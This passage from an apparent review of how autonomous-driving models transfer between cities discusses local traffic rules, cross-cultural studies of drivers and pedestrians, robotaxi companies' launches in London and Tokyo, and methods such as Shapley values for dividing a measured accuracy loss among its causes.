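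How much a local rule lowers a model's score depends on how often the rule applies, how often the model gets it wrong, and how the test scores the mistake. If a rule applies in one of every 200 test scenes and the planner always breaks it, the success rate falls by at most 0.5 percentage points, even if the violation endangers a child crossing in front of a school bus. A violation may also have no effect on the score. For example, Wang and colleagues' success rate would not fall if a vehicle ran a red light and reached its goal safely.

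The same difference in rules can also cause different errors depending on which city the planner was trained in. A planner trained in Manhattan that never turns right on red in San Francisco stays legal but may lose time and annoy the drivers behind it. A planner trained in San Francisco that turns right on red in Manhattan breaks the law. A score based on progress would penalise only the first planner, while a score based on violations would penalise only the second.

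Researchers could isolate the effect of a rule by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the jurisdiction. They would show a vision-language model the same junction twice, once labelled San Francisco and once labelled Manhattan, and count how often it chooses the correct action both times. A model that always waits at a red light would be right about Manhattan but wrong about whether San Francisco permits a right turn on red, so it couldn't pass by being cautious. A second version of the test would supply the relevant law as text. If accuracy rose sharply, the main problem would be that the model didn't know the rule. If accuracy stayed low, the model would be failing to recognise the situation or apply the rule. The equivalent test for a planner would run the same simulated junction under both laws and record violations separately from collisions and delay.

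## Observation and surveys of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians

A planner needs to know what traffic law requires at a junction and also predict what people will actually do there. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *driving culture* for the informal habits that local drivers share beyond the written rules. Studies that record people in two countries find differences in behaviour, but showing that culture causes them is much harder because roads, speeds, vehicles and traffic density usually differ too.

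### How closely drivers follow

The most common measure is the *time gap*, the time a car needs to cover the distance from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. Some studies instead report *time headway*, which is measured from front bumper to front bumper and therefore includes the length of the car ahead. A 4.5-metre car adds 0.32 seconds to the headway at 50 km/h and 0.16 seconds at 100 km/h. Some differences between countries are no larger than that, so comparing gaps from one study with headways from another can create or hide a difference.

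Liu and Selpi (2020), in *Comparison of Car-Following Behavior in Terms of Safety Indicators*, compared 12 drivers around Huzhou, China, with 24 in Gothenburg, Sweden, all on real roads. They also summarise earlier comparisons, two of which are in the table's last two rows. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2020), in *Differences in Freeway Car Following*, extracted 13,139 car-following periods from 54 drivers in Shanghai, China, and 5,025 from 58 drivers in Ann Arbor, United States.

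| Places | Conditions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huzhou and Gothenburg | 70 km/h limit | Mean time gap | 1.94 s and 1.56 s |
| Huzhou and Gothenburg | 90 km/h limit | Mean time gap | 2.17 s and 1.43 s |
| Huzhou and Gothenburg | 110 km/h limit | Mean time gap | 2.09 s and 1.79 s |
| Shanghai and Ann Arbor | Freeways | Median time gap | 1.73 s and 1.53 s |
| Tsukuba, Japan, and Southampton, UK | 50–69 km/h | Desired time headway | Just under 1.2 s and just under 1.0 s |
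| China and the Netherlands | Near junctions with signals | Mean time headway | 2.5–2.9 s in China, about 20–30% longer than in the Netherlands |

In each of these comparisons, the Asian drivers left more room. Liu and Selpi suggest that many Chinese drivers expect others to cut in and keep a longer gap for safety. But their Chinese participants were all driving instructors, who each drove a test car for 70 to 90 minutes, while the Swedish recordings come from a year-long field trial. The gaps also varied widely within each country, with standard deviations between 0.66 and 0.89 seconds. On the roads with limits of 70 and 110 km/h, the countries differed by about half a standard deviation or less.

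The difference in following distance between Shanghai and Ann Arbor depends on speed. Below 60 km/h, the Shanghai drivers followed more closely, and above 100 km/h, the Ann Arbor drivers did. The median speed was 70 km/h in Shanghai and 110 km/h in Ann Arbor, so the overall median gaps compare drivers in quite different traffic. Adding 0.2 seconds to every predicted gap when moving a model from Ann Arbor to Shanghai would make its predictions worse at low speeds.

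Another analysis of Shanghai drivers seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers* reports that their desired time headway was only a third of that in the American 100-Car Study. That figure isn't a measured gap. It is a parameter of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a car follows another. When both cars drive at the same steady speed *v*, the model gives a distance of

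gap = (*s*₀ + *vT*) / √(1 − (*v* / *v*₀)⁴)

where *s*₀ is the distance the driver keeps when stationary, *T* is the desired time headway and *v*₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. Suppose two drivers both have *T* = 1 second and *s*₀ = 2 metres, and both travel at 70 km/h. If one would choose 120 km/h on an empty road, the model gives a time gap of 1.17 seconds. If the other would choose 80 km/h, it gives 1.71 seconds. A lower speed limit could therefore lengthen the measured gap without any change in how closely a driver is willing to follow. Wang, Zhu and Wang did find lower free-flow speeds in Shanghai, which may explain part of the contradiction.

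### Speed, trucks and individual drivers

Drones can record every vehicle on a stretch of road, but the recorded sites are often poorly matched. *The highD Dataset* (2018) contains 16.5 hours of traffic on German motorways, while the Chinese drone dataset AD4CHE contains 5.12 hours, mostly in congestion. *PPTNet* (2025), a paper on predicting traffic flow, gives average speeds of 100.67 km/h for highD and 29.25 km/h for AD4CHE. Even if every driver in both datasets kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the average distance between cars would be about 42 metres in highD and 12 metres in AD4CHE.

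Following distance is a poor measure of driving culture because it also depends on speed. *Development of human-like automated driving following rules* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports significant differences in speed and distance between the German highD dataset and a Chinese one, but the difference in speed alone could produce the difference in distance. *Cross cultural analysis of car following dynamics* compared ten open datasets from several countries and found that their distributions overlapped substantially. The Chinese datasets had the shortest distances but a high *time to collision* (the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) of around 16 seconds. At a distance of 12 metres, that is a closing speed of only 2.7 km/h, which is typical of a slow queue and doesn't suggest aggressive driving.

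The mix of vehicles also affects the average headway. *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars* (2021) measured headways during lane changes in highD and found a mean of 1.53 seconds for cars and 2.76 for heavy vehicles. With these averages, raising the share of heavy vehicles from 10% to 30% would lengthen the overall mean from 1.65 to 1.90 seconds, even if no driver changed their behaviour. That increase is larger than the difference between the Shanghai and Ann Arbor medians.

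Drivers within one city also differ. *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (2018) fitted models to 42 drivers individually, using 2,100 car-following periods. The drivers differed enough that the study recommends simulating several types of driver instead of one average Shanghai driver.

Processing can change how driving appears in a dataset. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared robotaxis in Waymo's motion dataset with robotaxis they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix. Waymo's data under-represented short headways and abrupt braking. One possible cause is that Waymo's software smooths each path using later frames as well as earlier ones, though the robotaxis' driving software and the mix of cities also differed between the two datasets. If smoothing is the cause, a predictor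 trained on Waymo's data would predict gentler driving than actually occurs, even in the same city.

### Yielding at roundabouts and merges

Following another car involves little negotiation. For behaviour such as yielding, *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) provides better-matched sites across countries. Its drone recordings cover three roundabouts, in the United States, Germany and China, where entering vehicles must yield to those already inside. They also cover two merges, in Germany and China, where drivers from two lanes take turns. Traffic drives on the right at all five sites.

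*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) estimated how drivers enter the American and German roundabouts. An algorithm inferred from each driver's motion which of three policies the driver was following. The paper calls them egoism, courtesy and confidence.

| Inferred policy | American roundabout | German roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 38.2% | 50.6% |
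| Courtesy | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Egoism | 30.9% | 35.0% |

The paper attributes the difference to culture, but the comparison uses only one roundabout per country, so the difference could equally come from the roundabout's size, the view from its entrances or the amount of traffic. Data from a second American roundabout with the same yield rule would show how much the shares vary within a country. The sites also don't represent ordinary driving, because Zhan and colleagues chose places and rush hours with many close interactions.

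In *Analyses on the heterogeneity of carfollowing behaviour*, Chinese and German participants drove in a simulator, which removes differences in roads and traffic. Four of the five parameters used to describe each participant's driving changed with the scenario, as did the differences between the two groups. The German participants kept a higher minimum safety margin in one scenario, while the Chinese participants varied more in how sharply they accelerated in another. A predictor with a single "German" or "Chinese" setting would miss these changes between scenarios.

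### When a predictor expects the wrong gap

A driver waiting on a side road has to choose a gap in the main road's traffic. Suppose a predictor is trained in a city where drivers accept any gap of at least 5 seconds, then used in a city where they accept any gap of at least 3. These thresholds are invented, and real drivers don't all share one. The predictor will correctly predict that drivers in the new city refuse gaps under 3 seconds and accept gaps over 5, but it will wrongly predict that they refuse gaps between 3 and 5 seconds.

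How often that happens depends on the traffic. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second, the share of gaps longer than *t* seconds is *e*^(−*qt*).

| Vehicles per hour on the main road | Gaps over 3 s | Gaps over 5 s | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84.6% | 75.7% | 8.9% |
| 600 | 60.7% | 43.5% | 17.2% |
| 1,200 | 36.8% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 1,800 | 22.3% | 8.2% | 14.1% |

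The same difference in habits causes twice as many errors at 1,200 vehicles per hour as at 200. An accuracy loss measured on quiet streets would therefore underestimate the loss on busy ones.

The error also affects how an automated car brakes. If a driver pulls out 3 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the two are 42 metres apart. If the planner had predicted this, the car could stop in time by braking at 2.3 m/s². If the planner takes one second to correct its prediction, only 28 metres remain, and the car has to brake at 3.5 m/s². Braking this hard is uncomfortable and raises the risk of a collision from behind. A predictor moved in the other direction would make the car brake for drivers who were never going to pull out.

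When the automated car itself is waiting on the side road, a planner that requires a 5-second gap will hold up the traffic behind it. With 1,800 vehicles per hour on the main road, the car would wait an average of 17 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for a driver who accepts 3-second gaps.

Culture is only one possible reason for the shorter gaps. Zhan and colleagues describe busy junctions where a driver may wait for minutes and grow impatient, sometimes with other drivers honking behind. The same person might accept a 3-second gap there and a 5-second gap on a quiet road. If so, a predictor given the traffic flow and waiting time could learn how they affect the accepted gap in its source city, provided that city has some busy junctions. If drivers in the two cities accept different gaps even in identical traffic, the change is a concept shift, and these inputs won't be enough.

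### Pedestrians at red lights

Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, found a much larger difference between places than the driving studies did. They filmed pedestrians at three crossings in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. All seven crossings had signals and a speed limit of 50 km/h, and people walked across at similar speeds.

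| | Strasbourg | Nagoya |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings analysed | 3,814 | 1,631 |
| Crossed on red, all pedestrians | 41.9% | 2.1% |
| Crossed on red, of those who arrived during red | 76.3% | 5.7% |

The share of people who crossed on red differed more between the two cities than between men and women. The gap between the cities was 40 percentage points. Across both cities combined, 40.6% of men and 25.7% of women crossed on red, a gap of 15 points.

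The presence of other pedestrians also affected behaviour. In an earlier study by the same group, 67% of pedestrians in France and 6.9% in Japan crossed on red when nobody else was near. Pedestrians in Strasbourg were also twice as likely as those in Nagoya to follow someone who crossed on red. A predictor that treats each pedestrian separately would miss this effect, and the size of its error would vary by city.

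A predictor that assumed everyone who arrives during red will wait for green would be correct for 94% of these pedestrians in Nagoya and 24% in Strasbourg. A real predictor would do better because it also takes each person's movement as input, but it would still tend to react late to the first step off the kerb.

The two cities may differ in other ways that affect crossing. People crossed on red less often where there were more lanes, but the two cities had broadly similar numbers of lanes. The site descriptions leave out the number of vehicles and the length of the red phase, and long gaps in traffic or long waits would encourage people to cross. The study covers only one city per country, so it can't show whether behaviour in Strasbourg is typical of France. Pelé and colleagues suggest repeating it at other sites in both countries.

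They excluded crossings that involved cyclists, whose behaviour is harder to compare. In France, for example, a sign at some junctions lets cyclists pass a red light if they give way. A count of cyclists who ride through red lights would therefore mix legal and illegal behaviour, in proportions that depend on the signs at each junction.

### What drivers report about themselves

Questionnaires are cheaper than cameras and can reach thousands of people. British psychologists developed the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire around 1990. It asks drivers how often they commit deliberate violations such as speeding, make errors such as misjudging the speed of an oncoming car, and have lapses such as forgetting where they parked. Answers range from "never" to "nearly all the time".

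Survey answers may not match what people do. Drivers can't report errors they didn't notice, and may hide violations that their neighbours disapprove of. If disapproval is stronger in one country, its drivers could report fewer violations while committing just as many. "Occasionally" may mean once a week to one person and once a year to another. Honest answers also depend on how often drivers have the opportunity to break a rule. People who drive in constant congestion, for example, can seldom speed.

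Recordings avoid these problems of memory and honesty, but what they show still depends on how often drivers encounter conflicts with other road users. *The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study* (2022) used the same recording system as a large American study and compared drivers of similar age. The Shanghai drivers had far more crashes and near-crashes, although they were distracted less often. Denser traffic could produce this result by exposing each driver to more conflicts, even if the Shanghai drivers were no less careful.

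A questionnaire can suggest which habits to investigate in a new city, but a predictor needs quantities such as the shortest gap, in seconds, that a driver will accept, and drivers can't reliably report these.

### Behaviour's share of a model's loss

None of these studies measures how much of a model's transfer gap comes from behaviour. Lu and colleagues come close by transferring a driving model between motorway recordings from Germany, China and the United States. Their method infers what drivers seem to value from how they drive, then splits the result into a part that stays the same everywhere and weights that represent the local culture. To transfer the German model, they kept the shared part and refitted the weights with 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data.

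In one Chinese example, the refitted model's time to collision differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.95 seconds, while a different kind of model, trained on 30% of the Chinese data, was off by 3.43 seconds. This suggests that a model can adapt with little local data, but it doesn't show that the model adapted to culture. Most speeds were between 54 and 162 km/h in the German data and below 90 km/h in the other two datasets, so the new weights may mainly reflect slower traffic. The acceleration figures also need checking, because the paper gives identical acceleration errors along the road for its Chinese and American examples.

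Researchers could isolate behaviour more cleanly in a simulator by having Chinese and German participants drive through the same junctions in the same traffic. They would train one predictor on each group and test both predictors on both groups. Any transfer gap would then come from the drivers. Repeating the test with two random groups of Germans would measure the gap that individual differences produce by themselves.

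The planner that Wang and colleagues moved from Boston to Singapore adapted to Singapore's map without recordings of local drivers. On their score for resemblance to those drivers, the planner reached 0.680 before adapting and between 0.757 and 0.770 afterwards. The drivers' own recorded motion, converted to the planner's format, scored 0.806, so adapting closed 61% to 72% of the difference.

The rest can't be attributed to local habits alone. The score also counts collisions and road departures, so much of the improvement may come from staying on the road, and some of the remaining difference may come from the simulator's limits. The score also doesn't directly measure horn use, signalling or courtesy gestures, which Wang and colleagues mention as ways drivers communicate.

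## What robotaxi developers report from new cities

Robotaxi companies have to make the same software drive well in many cities. They could measure the transfer gap directly from their own recordings, often made with the same sensors in every city. But they mostly publish announcements for passengers and regulators, which describe what the engineers prepared for but rarely how much worse the software drove beforehand.

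### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo, which serves 15 American cities, has described its procedure most fully for London. In April 2026, Waymo (2026) listed the steps so far:

1. The cars go through tests on a closed course.
2. Trained local staff drive them by hand for tens of thousands of miles on London roads.
3. Engineers use these recordings to help train the software in a simulated London.
4. The software drives on public roads with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

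Driverless trips come later. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo planned to carry only its own employees at first. Panigrahi told Koopman that the London service will begin with a few cars in a small area.

The third step resembles NOMAD, in which Wang and colleagues took a planner trained in Boston and trained it further on Singapore's map. They published its success rate before and after the further training. Waymo gives no such figures for London, so outsiders cannot tell how much the local training helped.

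The amount of manual driving is small compared with the 170 million driverless miles that Waymo had recorded in the United States. Even 99,000 miles would be less than 0.06% of that total. The mileage doesn't show how much local data the models need, because the drives have more than one purpose. Waymo says on its London page that it uses them to map streets and check safety, as well as to adapt the software to the "specific nuances of each city's roadways".

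### London and Tokyo

Panigrahi says that cities differ in road layouts, driving styles, sirens, emergency lights and passenger behaviour. Some passengers, he says, want to get out right in front of a pub and others a block away. These preferences matter to the service but have little to do with the accuracy of a detector or planner.

On its London page, Waymo mentions the side of the road only to explain why its cars have the steering wheel on the left. The cars are Jaguar I-PACEs built for the American fleet. If Waymo has left their sensors unchanged, London and San Francisco would make a good comparison, because the cars and sensors would be the same in both cities.

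From the start, the companies named left-hand traffic and the city's density as differences in Tokyo, according to The Robot Report. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu first drove the cars manually in seven central wards. Waymo (2026) says this work began in April 2025 and mentions roads ranging from wide arterials to narrow local streets. By September 2026, the cars were driving autonomously with Nihon Kotsu crews supervising. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes them as "confidently navigating narrow neighborhood roads" and moving safely through dense crowds, but doesn't report how often the crews had to take over.

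Neither London nor Tokyo has a driverless service yet. Waymo had scheduled commercial service in London for September but still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Auto Express) now gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for a London launch. Waymo and its partners plan to open in Tokyo in 2027 and expand to about 100 cars. *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* (The Business Times) reports that Japan still requires a person in the driver's seat.

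Waymo's plans elsewhere are less advanced. It has said that Munich will be one of its first European deployments, alongside London, and that it is coming to Singapore. In October, Waymo (2026) also listed Madrid and Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028.

The time a company takes to enter a city is a poor measure of how difficult its streets are for the software, because regulation can delay a launch however well the cars drive. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo opened its service to everyone 14 weeks after announcing driverless trips for employees. Its cars have been in London since autumn 2025, and Auto Express attributes the delay there to a missing permit and missing guidelines from Transport for London.

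### The claim that one driver generalises

Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver and says that its method "ensures the Waymo Driver safely generalises to new environments". In machine learning, a model generalises if it works on data unlike its training data. Waymo's claim is weaker, since it covers a system already trained on local recordings and a simulated copy of the city. The claim could be true even if a system moved from Phoenix to London without local training would fail badly.

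Waymo offers its American safety record as evidence. It estimates that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

The miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so most of the 15 cities aren't in the analysis. All five have right-hand traffic and American signs, and none gets regular snow.

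A combined crash rate can hide a problem in one city. If a new city supplied 3% of the miles and Waymo's cars crashed three times as often there as elsewhere, the combined rate would rise by only 6%. Comparing Waymo with human drivers can also hide worse performance. If Waymo's crash rate doubled in a new city where people drove as safely as in the other five, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there.

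From a baseline of 0.7 crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 13 million miles in the new city to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate at the 5% significance level. A fleet that drove 200,000 miles a week would take more than a year to cover that distance. Safety-driver interventions are more frequent than injury crashes, so they would give an earlier indication, but only if the company published them with their causes.

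In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it is "unconvinced" that the results of American safety studies will carry over to London's complex road network. techUK, an industry body whose members also gave evidence to the inquiry, replied that some of the committee's concerns don't take full account of how well proven the technology is.

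Waymo's record in the five American areas is good evidence that it can prepare its system for a city and then operate it safely there. That record is weaker evidence about London, where traffic drives on the left, the signs and streets are different, and the cars have so far driven only with a specialist on board.

### Snow and low light

Denver could provide some of the missing evidence on snow. In its July announcement, Waymo grouped Denver with Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa and didn't mention snow or any special preparation. By November, Waymo was carrying passengers in Denver, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

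If Waymo's cars perform well in winter there, it would be hard to tell why. Waymo designed its sixth generation of sensors partly for extreme weather, according to Highways News' *Waymo driverless vehicles heading to Tokyo*, so success could come from better sensors, training on snowy roads, or keeping the cars off the road on the worst days. To separate these explanations, Waymo would have to report how each generation of sensors performed in the same snowfall and how many hours of service it cancelled.

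Low light is a more general problem that could affect some cities more than others. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* cites a University of Central Florida finding that autonomous vehicles had accidents five times as often in low light, such as dawn or dusk. At the equinoxes, the sun takes about 33 minutes after sunset to reach 6 degrees below the horizon in London, and 24 to 26 minutes in the five areas in Waymo's safety data. If current systems still have this weakness, the same software would have more accidents in London simply because it would spend more time driving in twilight.

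### Wayve, Tesla and the Chinese operators

The British company Wayve's system learns to drive from experience and uses ordinary GPS maps instead of high-precision local ones. In principle, this makes a new city cheaper to enter because nobody has to survey every lane first. But the model has to infer from its sensors some of what a detailed map would supply, such as which lanes lead where.

Uber and Wayve launched a service in London in September 2026. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) describes it as a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that each car has a human driver because the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a driver by law. The driver's presence therefore isn't evidence of a technical weakness.

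Chan (2026) describes an earlier test run in London in which Wayve's car avoided jaywalkers and cyclists and found its way through roadworks. The system can therefore handle some of London's difficulties, but the run is weak evidence of transfer because London is in Wayve's home country. Stronger evidence would be measurements of how well the British-trained system drove on its first day in another country and how many hours of local data it needed to match its performance at home.

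Tesla's most prominent claim is Elon Musk's prediction, reported in The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*, that millions of Tesla robotaxis would be in operation by the end of 2026. Even if that had come true, fleet size wouldn't show how well a system trained in one country drives in another.

The Chinese company WeRide is more direct about transfer. Its cars already operate as taxis in China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and it promises the "same proven performance" in Singapore, Just Auto reports. Traffic keeps right in those three countries and left in Singapore, so the move changes at least one major traffic rule. WeRide's evidence is 30,000 kilometres of safe autonomous driving in Singapore's Punggol district.

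That is too little driving to show much about safety. Waymo's benchmark for American human drivers is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate a driver would have a 93% chance of covering 30,000 kilometres without an injury crash. The driving was also repetitive. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Pony AI, WeRide take robotaxi rivalry to Singapore* (2025) reports that WeRide planned to use two approved routes in Punggol, and that its rival Pony.ai had a single 12-kilometre route. On a 12-kilometre route, 30,000 kilometres is 2,500 trips along the same streets. Poh and colleagues found that models can lose about as much accuracy on new streets in a familiar city as in a new city, so success on a fixed route doesn't show that the system could drive in the rest of Singapore.

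Baidu, another Chinese operator, has agreements with Uber and Lyft and is also preparing for London, according to The National (2026). Until a company publishes road results from a new city, its agreement to operate there provides no evidence of how well its driving models transfer.

### Failures: the city or a general weakness

When a robotaxi fails in a new city, the cause may be the city itself or a general weakness that happened to show up there. One way to tell is to check whether the same situation occurs in the company's older cities. The judgements in the last column of the table are based on this check.

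| Incident | Place | Likely role of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones | California and Arizona | Small |
| A Waymo car tried to pass a rolling police blockade | California | Small |
| Waymo cars stopped in the street during a power cut | San Francisco | Small |
| A Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop lights flashing | Austin | Small |
| A Wayve car mistook a parked car for the end of a queue | London | Affects how often it happens |
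| Waymo cars repeatedly reversed down a narrow street | London | Considerable, together with the choice of route |

Construction zones are the best-documented case. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over a software fault that could lead them into closed freeway construction zones. LBC reports that cars in California and Arizona had driven past ramp-closure signs. On 5 November, three more cars entered a construction zone in California. The state then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips in all its other markets.

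Waymo was already recording data in San Francisco and Phoenix for its 2019 dataset, so unfamiliarity with the region is an unlikely cause. Road type is a better explanation. Waymo can add freeways after it has opened on city streets, as it planned to do in Dallas, and a closed ramp looks different from roadworks on an urban street. The software can therefore encounter a distribution shift in a city where it already operates.

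The police blockade also weakens the idea that robotaxis have trouble with emergency services mainly because local signals are unfamiliar, since this car seems to have misread the police in Waymo's home state. Learning London's signals wouldn't help a car understand what a line of slow police cars is doing.

Newsbeast's *Ταξί χωρίς οδηγό αναμένεται να κυκλοφορήσουν στο Ηνωμένο Βασίλειο τον Σεπτέμβριο*, a Greek report based on the BBC's, puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 1,000 cars, more than in Los Angeles. The power cut therefore exposed a weakness in one of the cities Waymo knows best. The rarity of blackouts probably mattered more than the location, because even a large fleet collects little data on them.

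A video accompanying The Independent's article shows the Austin incident, but one video can't show how often Waymo's cars stop correctly for school buses. California also requires drivers to stop for them, so the rule wasn't new to Waymo. Moving to Austin could still have changed how often its cars encountered school buses, or on what kinds of road.

In London, the Wayve car waited behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road in Whitehall until the safety driver steered around it. Drivers also double-park in Boston, so self-driving cars there also have to tell a parked car from a waiting one. Narrow, crowded streets may make this problem more common and leave less room to pass.

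The clearest example of a local effect is the reversing cars that residents of a narrow street in Shoreditch complained about during overnight tests. Panigrahi explained that the cars were collecting data and had gone there much more often than passengers would have asked them to. Waymo had gathered enough data there, so it responded by avoiding the area. This solved the residents' problem, but it didn't show whether the software had improved on such streets.

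Failures can increase because a fleet drives more, even if new cities are no harder. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the growth in failures to unexpected situations as Waymo expands. But the company's analysed mileage also rose, from 220 million miles in March 2026 to 270 million in June. At a constant failure rate, its cars would have had as many failures in those three months as in their first 50 million miles, even without entering a new city. Failures per mile, listed by city and by months since launch, would show whether the new cities had higher failure rates.

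### The factors that developers name

Waymo gives enough detail about London and Tokyo to compare the differences it names in the statements cited here.

| Factor | London | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout or width | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic patterns or driving styles | Yes | Yes |
| Density or crowds | – | Yes |
| Side of the road | – | Yes |
| Sirens and emergency lights | Yes | – |
| Passengers' preferences | Yes | – |
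| Size of local cars | – | – |
| Light, weather or plants | – | – |

Developers cite roads and the behaviour of other drivers for both cities. Journalists cite much the same factors. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) points to the medieval layout, cyclists and jaywalkers, while The National contrasts London's winding streets with American grids and Abu Dhabi's planned roads.

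These lists can't be used to rank the sources of geographic shift, because they consist of things that a human driver would find difficult, and a model may have trouble with something else. Cars in Germany are 14 centimetres narrower, which doesn't make driving there harder for a person, but differences in box size caused much of the accuracy lost between KITTI and Waymo's data. Waymo may also have solved such problems without announcing it. Sensors and labelling rules are missing from the lists because a company can take both with it to a new city.

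Waymo names even fewer differences for its American launches. Waymo (2026) says San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa have "different personalities" but doesn't mention any difference in how people drive there. None of these announcements gives the software's score in a new city before local training, so readers can't calculate the total loss in accuracy or divide it among the factors.

### New vehicles and software

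Waymo also changes its vehicles while it expands. In the July announcement that named four new driverless cities, it introduced the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which was beginning autonomous tests with specialists on board. In Japan, Waymo has collected data with Jaguars. *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026) reports that tests of the Toyota bZ4X will begin there in 2027, the year the Tokyo service is due to open.

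A different car body can change the height and spacing of the cameras, and such changes lowered every camera detector's score in CamShift. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so they could lose much less accuracy, but any comparison between a Jaguar in San Francisco and a Toyota in Tokyo would still include that loss.

The software also changes. Panigrahi says that Waymo's models improve as they receive more varied data from the whole fleet. A system that enters Tokyo in 2027 will therefore have been trained on cities that were not in the 2025 version's data. A smoother launch could reflect either easier streets or a better model. Waymo could separate these effects by running the same version of the software on the same type of car in San Francisco and Tokyo in the same month. It could then test an older version on the Tokyo recordings to measure how much the software had improved.

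## Dividing a measured loss among its causes

Even if a developer published how much accuracy its software lost in a new city, researchers would still have to work out how much of the loss came from the lidar, the roads or the drivers. Methods exist for dividing a loss among its causes, but they have been developed mostly on medical and census data. The main difficulty is that the causes interact.

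### Why the shares depend on the order

The simplest definition of a factor's effect is the change in a model's score when only that factor switches from source to target. In a hypothetical example, a detector trained in city A with lidar A loses 10 points with lidar B in city A, 8 points with lidar A in city B, and 25 points when both change. The two effects add up to 18 points, so the other 7 come from an interaction between the factors. For example, a sparser lidar might reduce accuracy more on wide roads than on narrow streets.

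The share of the loss assigned to each factor then depends on which one switches first:

| Order | Lidar's share | City's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar first | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| City first | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Average of both orders | 13.5 | 11.5 | 25 |

The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. With *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

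φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*L*(*S* with *i*) − *L*(*S*)]

where *S* is any set of the other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in it, and *L*(*S*) is the loss when only the factors in *S* have switched. The sum runs over every possible *S*. The shares always add up to the total loss, and a factor that never changes the score gets zero. The calculation needs a score for every combination of factors, which means 4 scores for two factors but 2,048 for eleven.

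An average over orders isn't the right figure for every practical decision. If the developer in the example is certain to enter city B and is deciding whether to keep lidar A, keeping it avoids a loss of 17 points, not the average of 13.5.

The result also depends on which loss is divided. Most attribution methods divide the drop from the source score to the target score, which includes any difference in difficulty between the source and target data. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates this difference from the transfer gap in a simulation by comparing the source model with a predictor derived from the target distribution. To divide the transfer gap instead, researchers need such a reference model for every combination of factors.

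### Correcting one factor

A researcher can start from the target score and correct a single factor, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave predicted boxes the true sizes of the cars. This undoes the last switch in the order, so the gain includes the factor's interactions with every factor that changed before it. In the invented example, correcting the lidar would recover 17 points and correcting the city would recover 15, for a total of 32 points, or 128% of the loss. Two papers could therefore measure correctly and each attribute more than half of the same loss to a different factor.

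If either of two faults is enough to ruin a detection, correcting only one recovers almost nothing, so testing them separately makes both look unimportant. Zheng and colleagues saw a somewhat similar pattern in their camera corrections. Moving the coordinate origin helped a great deal only after they had aligned the focal length.

The method also requires true values for the target and assumes that the correction changes nothing else. For instance, the best anchor sizes in Eskandar and colleagues' tests may have compensated for errors unrelated to car size.

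### Testing every combination

A *factorial experiment* tests all combinations of the factors, and only this full set allows engineers to estimate interactions between them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) contrasts this with changing one factor at a time, using a sensor's detection distance as its example. It also warns about estimating effects from ordinary fleet recordings when the factors are strongly correlated, as lidar and city are across public datasets.

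An interaction can reverse the sign of an effect. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) trained a network on simulated lidar scans and tested it on other lidars, both in the same place and in a new one. In the same place, the network did worse on lidars with lower vertical resolution than on lidars with the same resolution as in training, but in the new place it did better on the lower-resolution lidars.

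In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) came closer to a full factorial test of driving itself. They trained camera-based models to steer on rural roads on dry summer days, then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user in the VISTA simulator. The table gives results for two of these factors, first averaged over their models and then for one model that uses image features from BLIP-2, a large vision-language model. The Shapley shares are calculated from their results.

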